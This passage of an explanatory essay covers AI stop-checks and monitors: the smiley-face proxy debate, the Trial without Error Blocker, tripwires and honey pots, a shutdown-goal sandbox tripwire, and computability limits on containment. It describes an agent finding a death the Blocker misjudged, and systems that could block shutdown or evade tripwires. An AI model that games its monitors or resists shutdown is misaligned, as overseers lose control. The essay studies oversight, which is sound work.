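Judge models raise the older question of how far a system's ability to understand a condition ensures that it will apply the condition as people meant. In Yudkowsky's best-known example on this subject, developers train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and then build an AI whose goal is to produce whatever the network recognises as a smile. The network might also classify a tiny drawing of a smiley face as a smile. The AI seems to work well during development because it cannot make such drawings in quantity, but once it is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with them.

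More training pictures wouldn't necessarily help. The network can learn a lot about faces from a million photographs of people, but those photographs don't determine where the boundary lies for objects unlike anything in them. Yudkowsky adds that even if the network did exclude drawings, the AI would still make as many smiling faces as the available matter allowed. The classifier learned the wrong concept, and smiles were also a poor proxy for happiness.

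Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, answered that the story needs an AI that is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face. He also objected, in *Reply to AIRisk*, that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network, when it is a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. But that separation seems to allow the combination Hibbard found absurd, because the means could include an excellent knowledge of faces while the motive still came from a poor classifier.

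Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, takes Hibbard's side and adds two arguments. The first is about checking code, his term for a part of the AI's program that compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended. An AI with such code would ask before filling the galaxy with smileys, and the programmers would say no. Yudkowsky had called a check of this kind "an extremely good idea", but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved, which would be tampering with the sensor in the terms used above. Loosemore asks why an AI that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first. In a longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says that this could happen only if the designers had ranked efficiency above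 the check, and that they could easily rank efficiency lower.

Loosemore's second, more ambitious argument is that an intelligent system would know that its reasoning can fail because its concepts have fuzzy edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long calculations short. Yet the AI in these stories treats its conclusion about smileys as beyond question, even while its makers protest. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and thinks that no coherent system could both know its reasoning is fallible and treat its conclusions as certain. He argues that a system built that way would notice the flaw in its design and modify itself to be safer.

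In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a critic disputes that Yudkowsky's AI is sure of itself in this way. The AI believes the protests and understands that its makers regard the goal as a mistake, but it carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want. The makers must also set the first version's goals before it is clever enough to help them, and by the time it understands what they meant, it is already pursuing the goals as written.

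The reply seems right about the second argument. Evidence can correct a system that believes a dead account is active, because that belief is an error about the world. Having a different goal from its owner's is not an error of this kind, so knowing that it is fallible gives the system no reason to change the goal. Loosemore's first argument holds up better. Designers can rank a check above other goals if they can write the check and if the AI counts rewiring its programmers as an action that needs permission. Both conditions require some of the careful specification that the check was supposed to make unnecessary.

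The order of events is also different for language models, which learn a great deal about what people mean from ordinary text before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Developers can draw on that understanding in the later training, which makes the stupid-genius version of the story less plausible than it was in 2014. But this doesn't show that the later training gives the model the motive the developers wanted.

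Loosemore's check is part of the agent's own program, so it depends on the agent giving it priority. An external check doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so the objection that the agent "knows but doesn't care" is much weaker against it, at least while the agent can't interfere with the checker. But an external checker can't draw on the agent's knowledge and has to recognise unacceptable damage for itself. If it learned to do so from examples, it may, like the smiling-face network, get cases wrong that weren't among them. It may also share the agent's errors if developers trained the two in similar ways.

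Loosemore prefers systems whose elements have "no transparent semantics" and which settle on an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once. He thinks they are safer than logical AI, in which each element stands for something in the world, because they take more context into account. This preference is awkward because neural networks are closer to the kind of system he prefers, and a programmer can't find a variable called "finished" in them.

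### Trial without Error

An owner can often recognise unacceptable damage without being able to define it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built a stop check on this basis in *Trial without Error*. They counted as a catastrophe any action that the person in charge considered unacceptable in all circumstances, including the first minutes of training, and didn't try to give a general definition.

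The agents learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. The software recorded each situation, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker then trained on these records to imitate the person's decisions. After that, the person left, the game returned to full speed, and the Blocker took over permanently.

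The Blocker scored each action and blocked any that scored above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues chose the threshold to avoid misses, accepting some false alarms. They also chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so the person had to recognise danger but didn't need to be good at the game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
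| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | About 1 death per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so zero is an impressive result for the first two games. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with. It even blocked every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that had previously been rewarded for doing so.

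Saunders and colleagues compared this with punishment alone, where the agent was penalized for a catastrophe but nobody blocked the action. In Pong and Road Runner, the agents kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty was larger than anything they could gain from the rest of the game. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it continues to learn. After the agent had avoided the forbidden zone for a while, it forgot how bad the zone was and had to find out again. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action kept changing, from about one in a billion to as much as 30%. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action, it no longer attempted the catastrophic one. A good record is therefore a weak reason to remove a checker from an agent that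 is still learning.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain from dying. A player who dies at the right moment on Level 1 gets to repeat part of it, and an agent that hasn't yet mastered Level 2 scores more that way. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for much of the training. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This looked unlike the deaths in the training examples, and the Blocker let it through. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

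The agent had no information that a Blocker existed. It tried actions at random and repeated those that earned reward, so in effect it searched for situations that the Blocker misjudged. Saunders and colleagues then reviewed the 20,000 labelled frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the network. That cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to the figure in the table, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

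The researchers could see that the first Blocker had failed because the game keeps an exact count of lives. R5 has no such counter, so if the clean-up agent caused a kind of damage that its checker didn't recognise, the checker's record would look excellent until customers complained.

### Why good behaviour makes the examples expensive

Saunders and colleagues also calculated what such a checker costs in human time:

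C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophe. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which multiply to a little over four hours of the person's time.

ρ was so low because a new agent blunders all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started with an agent like that, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms, the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year to see the agent reach every ledge it could fall from.

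The same arithmetic applies to the overnight job. Suppose one action in 100,000 is unacceptable and the owner needs ten seconds to judge each action. Finding 120 examples of unacceptable actions would then take her nearly four years of judging without a break. She would probably need more than 120, because that number was enough for a single forbidden strip of screen, and "damage the owner would not accept" covers many different things.

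Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the human work involved. One is to seek out catastrophes, which the owner could do fairly easily by running a reckless agent on a copy of the database, where mistakes do no harm. Another is to have people explain why an action is bad instead of only marking it as bad, so that the classifier needs fewer examples. A third is to call on the person only when the agent enters unfamiliar territory. This saves a great deal of time but requires a program that always recognises unfamiliar territory, which is another condition that needs judgement.

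Later work has mostly changed how the person and the classifier share the task. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) credits Saunders and colleagues with training agents "without a single catastrophe", but this is true of only two of the three games. It also describes a project by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations. This resembles the Simplex arrangement, but the checker and the backup controller are both learned, so there is no proof that the system is safe.

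In robotics, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most such systems still rely on a human operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives all three tasks to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot. That should help with distribution shift, the gap between the cases a learned system trained on and those it meets later, because the second agent keeps learning from the robot's newest behaviour. The Road Runner Blocker, by contrast, had stopped learning long before the agent found the corner. Even so, nine years after *Trial without Error*, the design still keeps a human who can take over.

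### Tripwires

A stopping condition can also depend on what a system is able to do, before it has done anything wrong. Bostrom's book calls automatic checks of this kind tripwires. *Superintelligence 13* summarises them as tests that run without the system's knowledge and shut it down if its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its thinking crosses some boundary. Developers can combine them with "honey pots", temptations that lead an untrustworthy system to reveal itself.

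Behaviour is the easiest of the three to test. The owner could add a table named "payment cards" to the database, fill it with invented numbers and halt the agent the first time it reads the table. The clean-up never requires that table, so the rule is as exact as R3 and covers a small part of what R5 is meant to catch. It would sometimes halt a harmless agent that was looking through every table to learn how the database is organised, and it would miss any agent that did damage without reading the added table.

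Ability is much harder to test. Developers give the system tasks and treat the score as a proxy for ability. A low score may mean that the system lacks the ability, that the tasks were badly chosen or that the system didn't try. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) warns that a system with reasons to keep running may already be able to prevent its shutdown by the time a test shows it to be dangerously capable. He also notes that people setting tripwires may not know what to look for, particularly if the system is trying to avoid detection.

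His own proposal is to make the dangerous ability itself trigger the halt, so that nobody has to measure it. Developers would give the AI the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. They would place it in a fairly weak sandbox, with an off switch just outside and a much stronger sandbox around both. For example, the switch could be a public web page that shuts the system down after a single visit. The AI would visit the page as soon as it gained unrestricted access to the web, and until then it would do its work.

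Conitzer acknowledges weaknesses in this tripwire. Developers still have to guess which abilities are dangerous and make sure each one opens the inner sandbox before it allows any harm. They also have to give the AI the intended goal, which training may not do reliably. A language model that had learned to always complete its tasks might put off the shutdown until it finished its work. The tripwire therefore depends on the system's motives, as Loosemore's checking code does. It also depends on the developers, who might respond to an early shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the system.

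## What computability theory rules out and what it leaves open

All the checks described so far act while the agent is working, but it would be better to know the outcome before it starts. The owner would give the checker the agent's complete program, including its weights, and a copy of the database, and the checker would report whether the agent will ever delete an active customer's record. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute, shows that no checker can do this correctly for every agent. Some writers have concluded that nobody can contain an advanced AI at all, which is a much stronger claim.

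### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can give the right answer for every program and input.

The proof supposes that somebody has written such a program, HALTS, and uses it to build another:

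```
contrary(p):
    if HALTS(p, p):   loop forever
    else:             stop
```

The program "contrary" takes the text of any program p, uses HALTS to predict whether p stops when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When "contrary" runs on its own text, it loops forever if HALTS predicts that it will stop, and it stops if HALTS predicts that it will loop forever. HALTS is wrong either way, so no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will stop on that input.

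The same limit applies to predicting damage. Consider this agent:

```
agent(program, input):
    run program on input, sealed off from the database
    delete all customers
```

The agent deletes the customers if and only if the program inside it stops. With a checker that always predicted deletion correctly, we could solve the halting problem by building this agent around any program and reading the checker's prediction. The halting problem is unsolvable, so no such checker can exist.

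For example, the program inside the agent might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Mathematicians have spent more than 250 years on this problem without finding such a number or proving that none exists. A checker that could predict what this agent will do would settle it.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about a program's behaviour. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't, no checker can always determine whether a given program has it. "Never deletes an active customer" is such a property.

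A checker can, however, easily determine some properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a delete command. If a program contains none and has no way of running other code, it can't delete anything, and the checker can safely approve it. The checker would also reject some harmless programs, such as one whose delete command never runs, so it has false alarms but no misses. Rice's theorem allows such a checker, but rules out one that always reaches a verdict and has neither false alarms nor misses over all possible programs.

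### Can a superintelligence be contained?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Their argument has five steps:

1. To contain the AI, people need a procedure that halts it whenever running it would harm humans and otherwise lets it run.
2. The procedure must therefore predict whether the AI's program, given the state of the world as input, will cause harm.
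3. The AI can simulate any program, and the state of the world can include any input to that program.
4. The AI has at least one operation that harms humans and takes a finite time.
5. It could therefore run an arbitrary program and then carry out the harmful operation. Harm would follow if and only if the program stopped, so predicting the harm would solve the halting problem.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" concludes that containment is "incomputable". It also argues from Rice's theorem that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, which would make tripwires that test a system's abilities less reliable.

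The mathematics is sound, but the argument requires the containment procedure to let every harmless AI run. Without that requirement, a procedure that halts everything would contain the AI perfectly but be useless, and a better one would allow only what it could prove harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, but say their error rate could be very small and never zero. However, all the errors could be false alarms, which for an agent that cleans up a database would mean some lost nights of work.

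*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects to a different part of the argument. It points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The response adds that an AI that can run any program needn't do so, and that its designers could build it not to.

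Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard prediction is, but the example also supports the reply. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021, about 40 simple programs with only five internal states seemed to run forever, but nobody had yet proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. So people can answer particular cases of a problem that has no general solution, although this one took decades and the programs were tiny.

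CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs isn't quite sufficient, though, because a particular program can raise the whole halting problem if it runs whatever code people give it. The Python interpreter is one such program, and no checker can predict, for every script the interpreter might receive, whether the script will ever finish. Many agents are similar because they write and run code. The clean-up agent might well write a script to match misspelled addresses, and forbidding this would make it much less useful.

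A time limit is a milder restriction that also works. No checker can determine for every script whether it will ever delete an active customer's record, but a checker can always determine whether a script will do so within ten minutes by running it for that long on a copy of the database. The copy has to match the original, and the script has to receive the same inputs in both runs, including any random numbers.

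CSER also cautions that a program may be predictable in principle but too complicated for people to predict in practice. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider accepts the impossibility proof but reaches a conclusion that the proof's critics could share. Haider would give up on complete control and put the money and computing power into detecting and limiting departures from expected behaviour.

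### Agents that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose avoiding the problem by building only systems that are guaranteed to have the desired property. Developers would start with a few components that provably have it and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so nobody would need to check an arbitrary AI. A version of the paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

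Halting is the main example. One pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes because it consists of a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. An agent runs the network in a loop, which could run forever without a counter such as the owner's step limit.

Melo and colleagues say that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether it has them. This is true only if the system's inputs are bounded as well. The following agent halts whatever number n it receives:

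```
agent(n):
    run program for n steps, sealed off from the database
    if the program has stopped:   delete all customers
```

But to determine whether any n leads to a deletion, a checker would have to determine whether the program ever stops, which is the halting problem again.

The networks that Melo and colleagues discuss don't have this difficulty because their inputs have a fixed length. There are 2^L possible inputs of L bits, so a checker could in principle try them all. In practice there are far too many, since even 1,000 bits allow about 10^301 possibilities. Much the same applies to the objection that Turing's theorem doesn't apply to real computers because their memories are finite. A sealed-off computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, so it must stop or repeat a state within that many steps. Melo and colleagues answer that checking it would take a much bigger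 computer, which somebody would then have to check with an even bigger one.

Halting also does not prevent harm. An agent that empties the customer table and then stops has halted as designed. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a "judge" program that replaces any output it rejects with a harmless one, much as a shield replaces unsafe actions.

That is a real guarantee, but only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. To define it, the owner would have to write down R5. The judge also needs a record of what has already happened. Without one, it might approve 3,000 deletions one by one because each looks routine.

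### Systems that change themselves

Some systems keep learning in use, and future ones might rewrite their own programs. A developer who has proved such a system safe would like to know that it will still be safe after its next change. Rice's theorem can apply here too, because staying safe after a change can itself be a property of what a program does. Under fairly mild conditions, no checker can determine for every program whether it has this property.

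People can sometimes certify a system permanently even if it never stops changing. Suppose that the clean-up agent rewrites the format of its morning report every night, but nothing it rewrites can affect the code that deletes records. A proof that the agent can't delete active customers then survives every change. The conclusion that people can never permanently certify a truly general AI follows only if "general" means free to change itself in any way, and a system could be extremely capable without that freedom.

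A similar argument concerns supervisors. A supervisor that could verify everything a general AI might do would have to be just as general, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. This is a fair objection to relying on one unrestricted, self-modifying AI to certify another. It doesn't apply to the $200 limit, which is a few lines of fixed code that compare two numbers, because the limit doesn't depend on verifying all of the agent's possible behaviour in advance.

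Testing is more vulnerable, because for any finite set of tests chosen in advance, there is a program that passes them all and fails on every other input. The program needs only a table of good answers to the tests and a bad answer for everything else. This doesn't show that training produces such programs, but it does show that passing the tests, however many there are, doesn't prove that a program will do well on other inputs. Repeating the tests after every change doesn't remove this limit, and the new version will be in use before the tests finish unless developers keep the system paused until then.

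### Watching instead of predicting

No checker can correctly predict, for every agent of the deleting kind, whether it will reach its last line. But a checker between the agent and the database can block the delete command when it arrives, without predicting whether it will. If the program inside the agent runs forever, the command never arrives and the customers are safe.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) makes this distinction precise. A checker that approves or rejects programs before they run can enforce only rules that are decidable over all programs. One of its examples is a rule against writing to a disk's boot sector, which a computer reads when it starts up. By Rice's theorem, no advance check can decide for every program whether it will ever break this rule. But a checker that watches each write can enforce the rule by comparing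 the write's location with a list of forbidden locations. R3, the owner's rule against writes outside the customer table, works the same way.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies checkers that observe a system's steps and terminate the system when it is about to break a rule. These checkers have no information about what the system will do later or what it might have done instead. Schneider proved that these checkers can enforce only safety properties.

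A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never spends more than $200. Any violation occurs at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo it. More exactly, write σ for a run of the system and σ[..i] for its first i steps. A requirement is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates it, there is some i such that

every possible continuation of σ[..i] also violates it.

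A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent eventually deletes every dead account. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later.

To prove Schneider's result, suppose that a checker enforces a requirement exactly, with no misses and no false alarms. It must halt every violating run at some point, based only on the steps so far and the one about to happen. It would therefore halt every other run that begins with the same steps. Since it has no false alarms, those runs must violate the requirement too, so the requirement meets the definition of a safety property.

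Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, because no single run can show whether the system has met them. Suppose an agent reports "done" at 3:00 if a certain customer is in debt and at 3:01 if he isn't. Anyone who knows what the two times mean learns whether the customer is in debt, but a run that ends at 3:01 shows no sign of the leak. To detect it, a checker would have to compare that run with runs that never took place. Schneider notes that checkers described as preventing information leaks actually enforce some stricter rule.

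One of Schneider's examples is a rule that forbids sending messages once a program has read a file. The checker needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, in which any attempt to send a message ends the program. The owner could use a rule like this to stop the agent from copying the customer table to an outside address, which R3 doesn't prevent. The rule would be restrictive, since the agent has to read the table almost immediately and couldn't send anything afterwards. If another company runs the language model, the rule would need an exception for the records that the loop sends to the model. The owner would also have to identify every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in a system.

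In Schneider's framework, several checkers running side by side jointly enforce all of their rules, so the owner can write R1, R2 and R3 separately. She can also replace a rule that is hard to check with a stricter one that is easy to check, though this causes more false alarms.

### What a deadline adds

The owner's requirement that the clean-up eventually finish is a liveness property. However long the checker watches, it can't rule out that the agent will finish later. A requirement that the clean-up finish within eight hours is a safety property, because if duplicates remain after eight hours, the agent has failed and nothing it does afterwards can change that.

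A deadline therefore lets the checker detect the failure but not prevent it. Halting the agent before the eighth hour leaves the work unfinished, and the deadline still passes. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody should wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. The rule is a safety property, but a checker that can only halt a program can't enforce it.

He adds that the checker could enforce the rule if the rule set its limit in program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps. This is correct but of limited help, because the job may be left unfinished. If the rule is that the job must not remain unfinished for more than 5,000 steps, the checker can satisfy it by halting the agent at step 5,000 with the table still full of duplicates.

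R1 avoids the difficulty because it requires only that the agent take no action after eight hours, not that it finish anything. The checker can enforce this by blocking actions, provided that each action has its own timer. The deadline gives the owner a definite time to stop paying and look at the results.

### What the checker must see and block

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) refines Schneider's result by separating steps that a checker can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A rule is enforceable only if every violation happens at a step the checker can block.

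A checker can enforce a rule even if it can't block the event that activates the rule. Basin and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids logins for a short time after a failure. The checker can't prevent the failure, but it can observe it and then refuse logins. Similarly, if the owner forbids deletions after a failed backup until another backup succeeds, the checker can enforce this by blocking deletions, even though it can't control whether backups fail.

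They contrast this with a rule that every request must receive a response within three units of time. By the time the checker detects a late response, the violation has already happened. In the database example, suppose the agent locks each customer's record while merging it and must unlock it within ten minutes so that staff can take orders. Halting a slow agent makes things worse because the record stays locked. The checker needs to be able to unlock the record itself, a recovery action like the F-16's automatic pull-up.

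A checker that can hold actions back can also enforce some rules that a halting checker can't. For example, the owner may want every deletion logged. If the agent normally deletes first and logs afterwards, a checker that can only halt must either interrupt a proper deletion or allow one that might never be logged. A checker that can hold actions back can delay the deletion until the log entry arrives, then release both.

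The checker must also be able to compute its verdict. "Never start a script that would run forever" is a safety property, because the violation happens when the script starts. But to enforce it exactly, the checker would have to solve the halting problem at that moment. So Schneider's theorem gives only an upper limit on what watching can achieve, as Hamlen and colleagues emphasise. The owner would do better to let the script start and give it a time limit.

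Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the checker or hide steps from it. Schneider explicitly assumes this, and computability theory provides no way to ensure it.

R5 has the form of a safety property, since unacceptable damage happens at some definite moment. Neither Turing's theorem nor Schneider's rules out a checker for it. The other conditions are harder to meet. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a checker that fails because it can't observe the relevant events from one that observes them but can't compute the answer. A checker for R5 mostly has the first problem. Whether deleting an account was acceptable may depend on what its holder would have bought next month, which the checker can't learn from the database however much computing power it has.

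### Verifying a fixed network

Systems that are limited enough can still be verified in advance. Questions about a trained network's output are decidable if its weights no longer change and its inputs lie within fixed limits. Many networks can be checked by much better methods than trying every input.

Suppose that a checker contains a tiny network that scores how dangerous a database command is. Its input x is the share of the customer table that the command would change, from 0 to 1, and its score is

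3 × max(0, x − 0.2) − 2 × max(0, x − 0.6)

The checker blocks any command that scores 0.8 or more. The owner wants proof that it will block every command that changes at least half of the table. There are infinitely many values of x to consider, but each of the two "max" units is either off, giving zero, or on, giving the number inside it. This leaves two cases:

- From x = 0.5 to 0.6, only the first unit is on. The score is 3x − 0.6, which rises from 0.9 to 1.2.
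- From x = 0.6 to 1, both units are on. The score is x + 0.6, which rises from 1.2 to 1.6.

The score never falls below 0.9, so the checker can't miss such a command, as long as something measures x correctly.

Larger networks are harder because the number of cases can grow exponentially. With n units of this kind, there are up to 2^n combinations of on and off, or about 10^90 for a very small network of 300 units. Verification programs avoid most of this work by ruling out large groups of combinations at once, but they can still take impossibly long on hard problems.

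This probably isn't a fault in the programs. Finding an input that breaks a requirement is NP-complete. This means that such an input is easy to confirm once somebody has found it, but finding it is as hard as solving a large family of puzzles for which no fast general method is known. A network can encode a puzzle of this kind directly. Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1, and take the condition "a is 1, or b is 1, or c is 0". The expression

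1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If a network adds up m expressions like this one, each for a different condition, its output reaches m only when all the conditions hold together. To prove that the output never reaches m, a verifier has to prove that the puzzle has no solution.

Exact verification therefore suits small networks with few inputs much better than language models with billions of weights. The problem with R5 also returns with language models, because R5, unlike "the score is at least 0.8", isn't a statement about numbers that a verifier could prove. A more realistic plan is to leave the large model unverified and verify a small network inside the checker that takes a few measured quantities, like x, as inputs.

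## How fire-alarm triggers are set, and how far the comparison holds

A proof like the one above can show that a checker blocks every command scoring 0.8 or more, but not that 0.8 is the right threshold. Smoke-alarm makers faced the same problem, and they set their thresholds mainly by burning things in a closed room and measuring the smoke.

### What a smoke alarm measures

Household smoke alarms have an ionisation sensor, a photoelectric (or optical) sensor, or both. An ionisation sensor contains a speck of radioactive americium, which charges the air between two electrodes so that a small current flows. Smoke particles attach to the charged molecules and carry them off, so the current falls. A photoelectric sensor shines a beam of light past a detector that sits at an angle to it. Smoke scatters some of the light onto the detector.

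Chagger explains in *Characterising the smoke produced from modern materials and evaluating smoke detectors* why each type of detector suits a different fire. Flames give off many small particles, which remove a lot of charge but scatter little light. Smouldering material gives off fewer, larger particles, which scatter light well but remove less charge. Both sensors measure a proxy for fire, and each responds to some kinds of smoke better than others.

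To compare alarms, engineers need a scale of smoke thickness that works for both types. American standards use obscuration, which is the share of light that smoke blocks over one foot. If smoke blocks a fraction O of the light in each foot, the fraction that gets through d feet is

T = (1 − O)^d

Testers put a lamp and a light meter five feet apart, just below the ceiling. If 81.5% of the light gets through the smoke, the obscuration is 4% per foot, because 0.96^5 = 0.815. The same smoke blocks about 12.5% of the light per metre. European standards use decibels per metre, and smoke measured at 2 dB/m blocks about 37% of the light in each metre.

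### Test fires and hamburgers

UL 217, the American standard for household smoke alarms, includes a test in which smoke from a smouldering cotton wick slowly thickens inside a box. According to Cleary (2016), *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms*, the alarm must sound when the smoke blocks between 0.5% and 4% of the light per foot. These limits prevent missed fires and alarms set off by almost no smoke.

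The European standard for home smoke alarms is EN 14604, *Smoke alarm devices* (2005). As Chagger describes the test, a laboratory takes twenty alarms of one model, finds the angle at which they detect smoke worst, and picks the four least sensitive. It mounts those four in a room at their worst angle and lights four fires in turn: smouldering wood, glowing cotton, burning polyurethane foam and burning heptane, a liquid fuel. The test of a smouldering fire ends when the smoke reaches 2 dB/m, and the test of a flaming fire ends at a similar limit based on ionisation.

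The limits should depend on how long people need to get out. In 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) burned furniture in real houses. According to NIST's *Upgraded smoke alarm performance standards (2010s)*, the average time available to escape a flaming fire had fallen from 17 minutes in the 1970s tests to three. Homes had more open floor plans and more to burn, including foam padding. In *Improving Smoke Alarm Performance*, Cleary (2014) used full-scale fires and an analysis of escape times to argue for new limits for burning foam. The 2015 edition of UL 217 requires an alarm to sound by the time smoke blocks 5% of light per foot when foam is in flames, and 12% when it smoulders.

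More sensitive alarms also react more to cooking, so the standard gained a third test. Two frozen hamburgers are cooked under an electric grill, with the alarms ten feet from the cooker, according to ULSE's *Helping to Reduce Cooking Nuisance Alarms with UL 217*. An alarm fails if it sounds before the obscuration exceeds 1.5% per foot. Cleary calls the choice of that limit "somewhat subjective" and says the panel apparently chose it to challenge the alarms then on sale.

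None of the 45 existing models Cleary tried met all three limits, although the range between 1.5% and 5% seems to leave plenty of room for a trigger. The table shows how many models met each limit in all three test runs.

| Sensors in the alarm | Models | Flaming foam | Smouldering foam | Silent for hamburgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoelectric, no ionisation | 23 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| Ionisation, no photoelectric | 18 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
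| Both | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The usable range between the limits is narrower than it appears because the sensors don't measure obscuration directly. Smoke from flaming foam can block a lot of light but scatter little of it onto a photoelectric sensor, so an alarm that ignores thin hamburger smoke may also ignore thicker foam smoke. Fitting both types of sensor nearly eliminated missed fires, but all four models with both sounded too early in every hamburger test.

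After manufacturers redesigned their alarms, Mensch, Veley and Cleary tested four of the new models against six older ones (*Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, 2024). They cooked ten kinds of food in a mock kitchen, with the alarms about two metres from the cooker. With the extractor hood off, the new models sounded in 31% of the tests, compared with 43% for the older ionisation models, 21% for the older combined models and 12% for the older photoelectric models. Bacon set off the new models 83% of the time. Dark toast set off the older ionisation models every time but never the older photoelectric ones, because toast gives off particles that hardly block light.

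NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires* quotes Mensch as saying that "cooking is almost a fire," but it concludes that the standard is working. The new alarms should detect more kinds of fire, and as a group they don't sound more often during cooking. That is a fair reading of a small sample. But passing one cooking test didn't make the alarms resistant to cooking in general, and the older photoelectric models that did best during cooking belong to the group that failed the flaming-foam test.

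### False alarms and missing batteries

Fire services in England attended 255,047 false fire alarms and 170,597 fires in the year ending March 2026, according to figures published by Fire Risk Assessment Network, a commercial site. Only 39,859 of those fires were in buildings, so there were more than six false alarms for each building fire. This ratio isn't the error rate of smoke alarms, because the false alarms include mistaken and malicious calls from the public and exclude unreported alarms, such as those set off by burnt toast. The government's *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* gives false alarms as one of the two main reasons why most fire services now attend more incidents per head than they did ten years ago.

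False alarms also lead people to switch alarms off. An older study by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reported that people had disabled as many as 20% of the smoke alarms installed in American homes, often because cooking kept setting them off. Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms* describes an analysis of American home fires between 2012 and 2016 that found a missing or disconnected battery in 43% of the cases where an alarm had malfunctioned. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, a National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) report on the same years, found that mains-powered alarms worked in 94% of the fires large enough to set them off and battery-powered ones in 81%.

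Households are sometimes wrong about whether their smoke alarms work. In a recent CPSC survey, 33% of households said they never tested their alarms. About 16% of homes that believed all their alarms worked found at least one with a problem, as Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *NFPA highlights importance of working smoke alarms in U.S. homes* reports.

Even so, smoke alarms seem to do a lot of good. Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024) gives the NFPA's estimate that working alarms reduce the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of household that keeps its alarms working.

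### The comparison at its strongest

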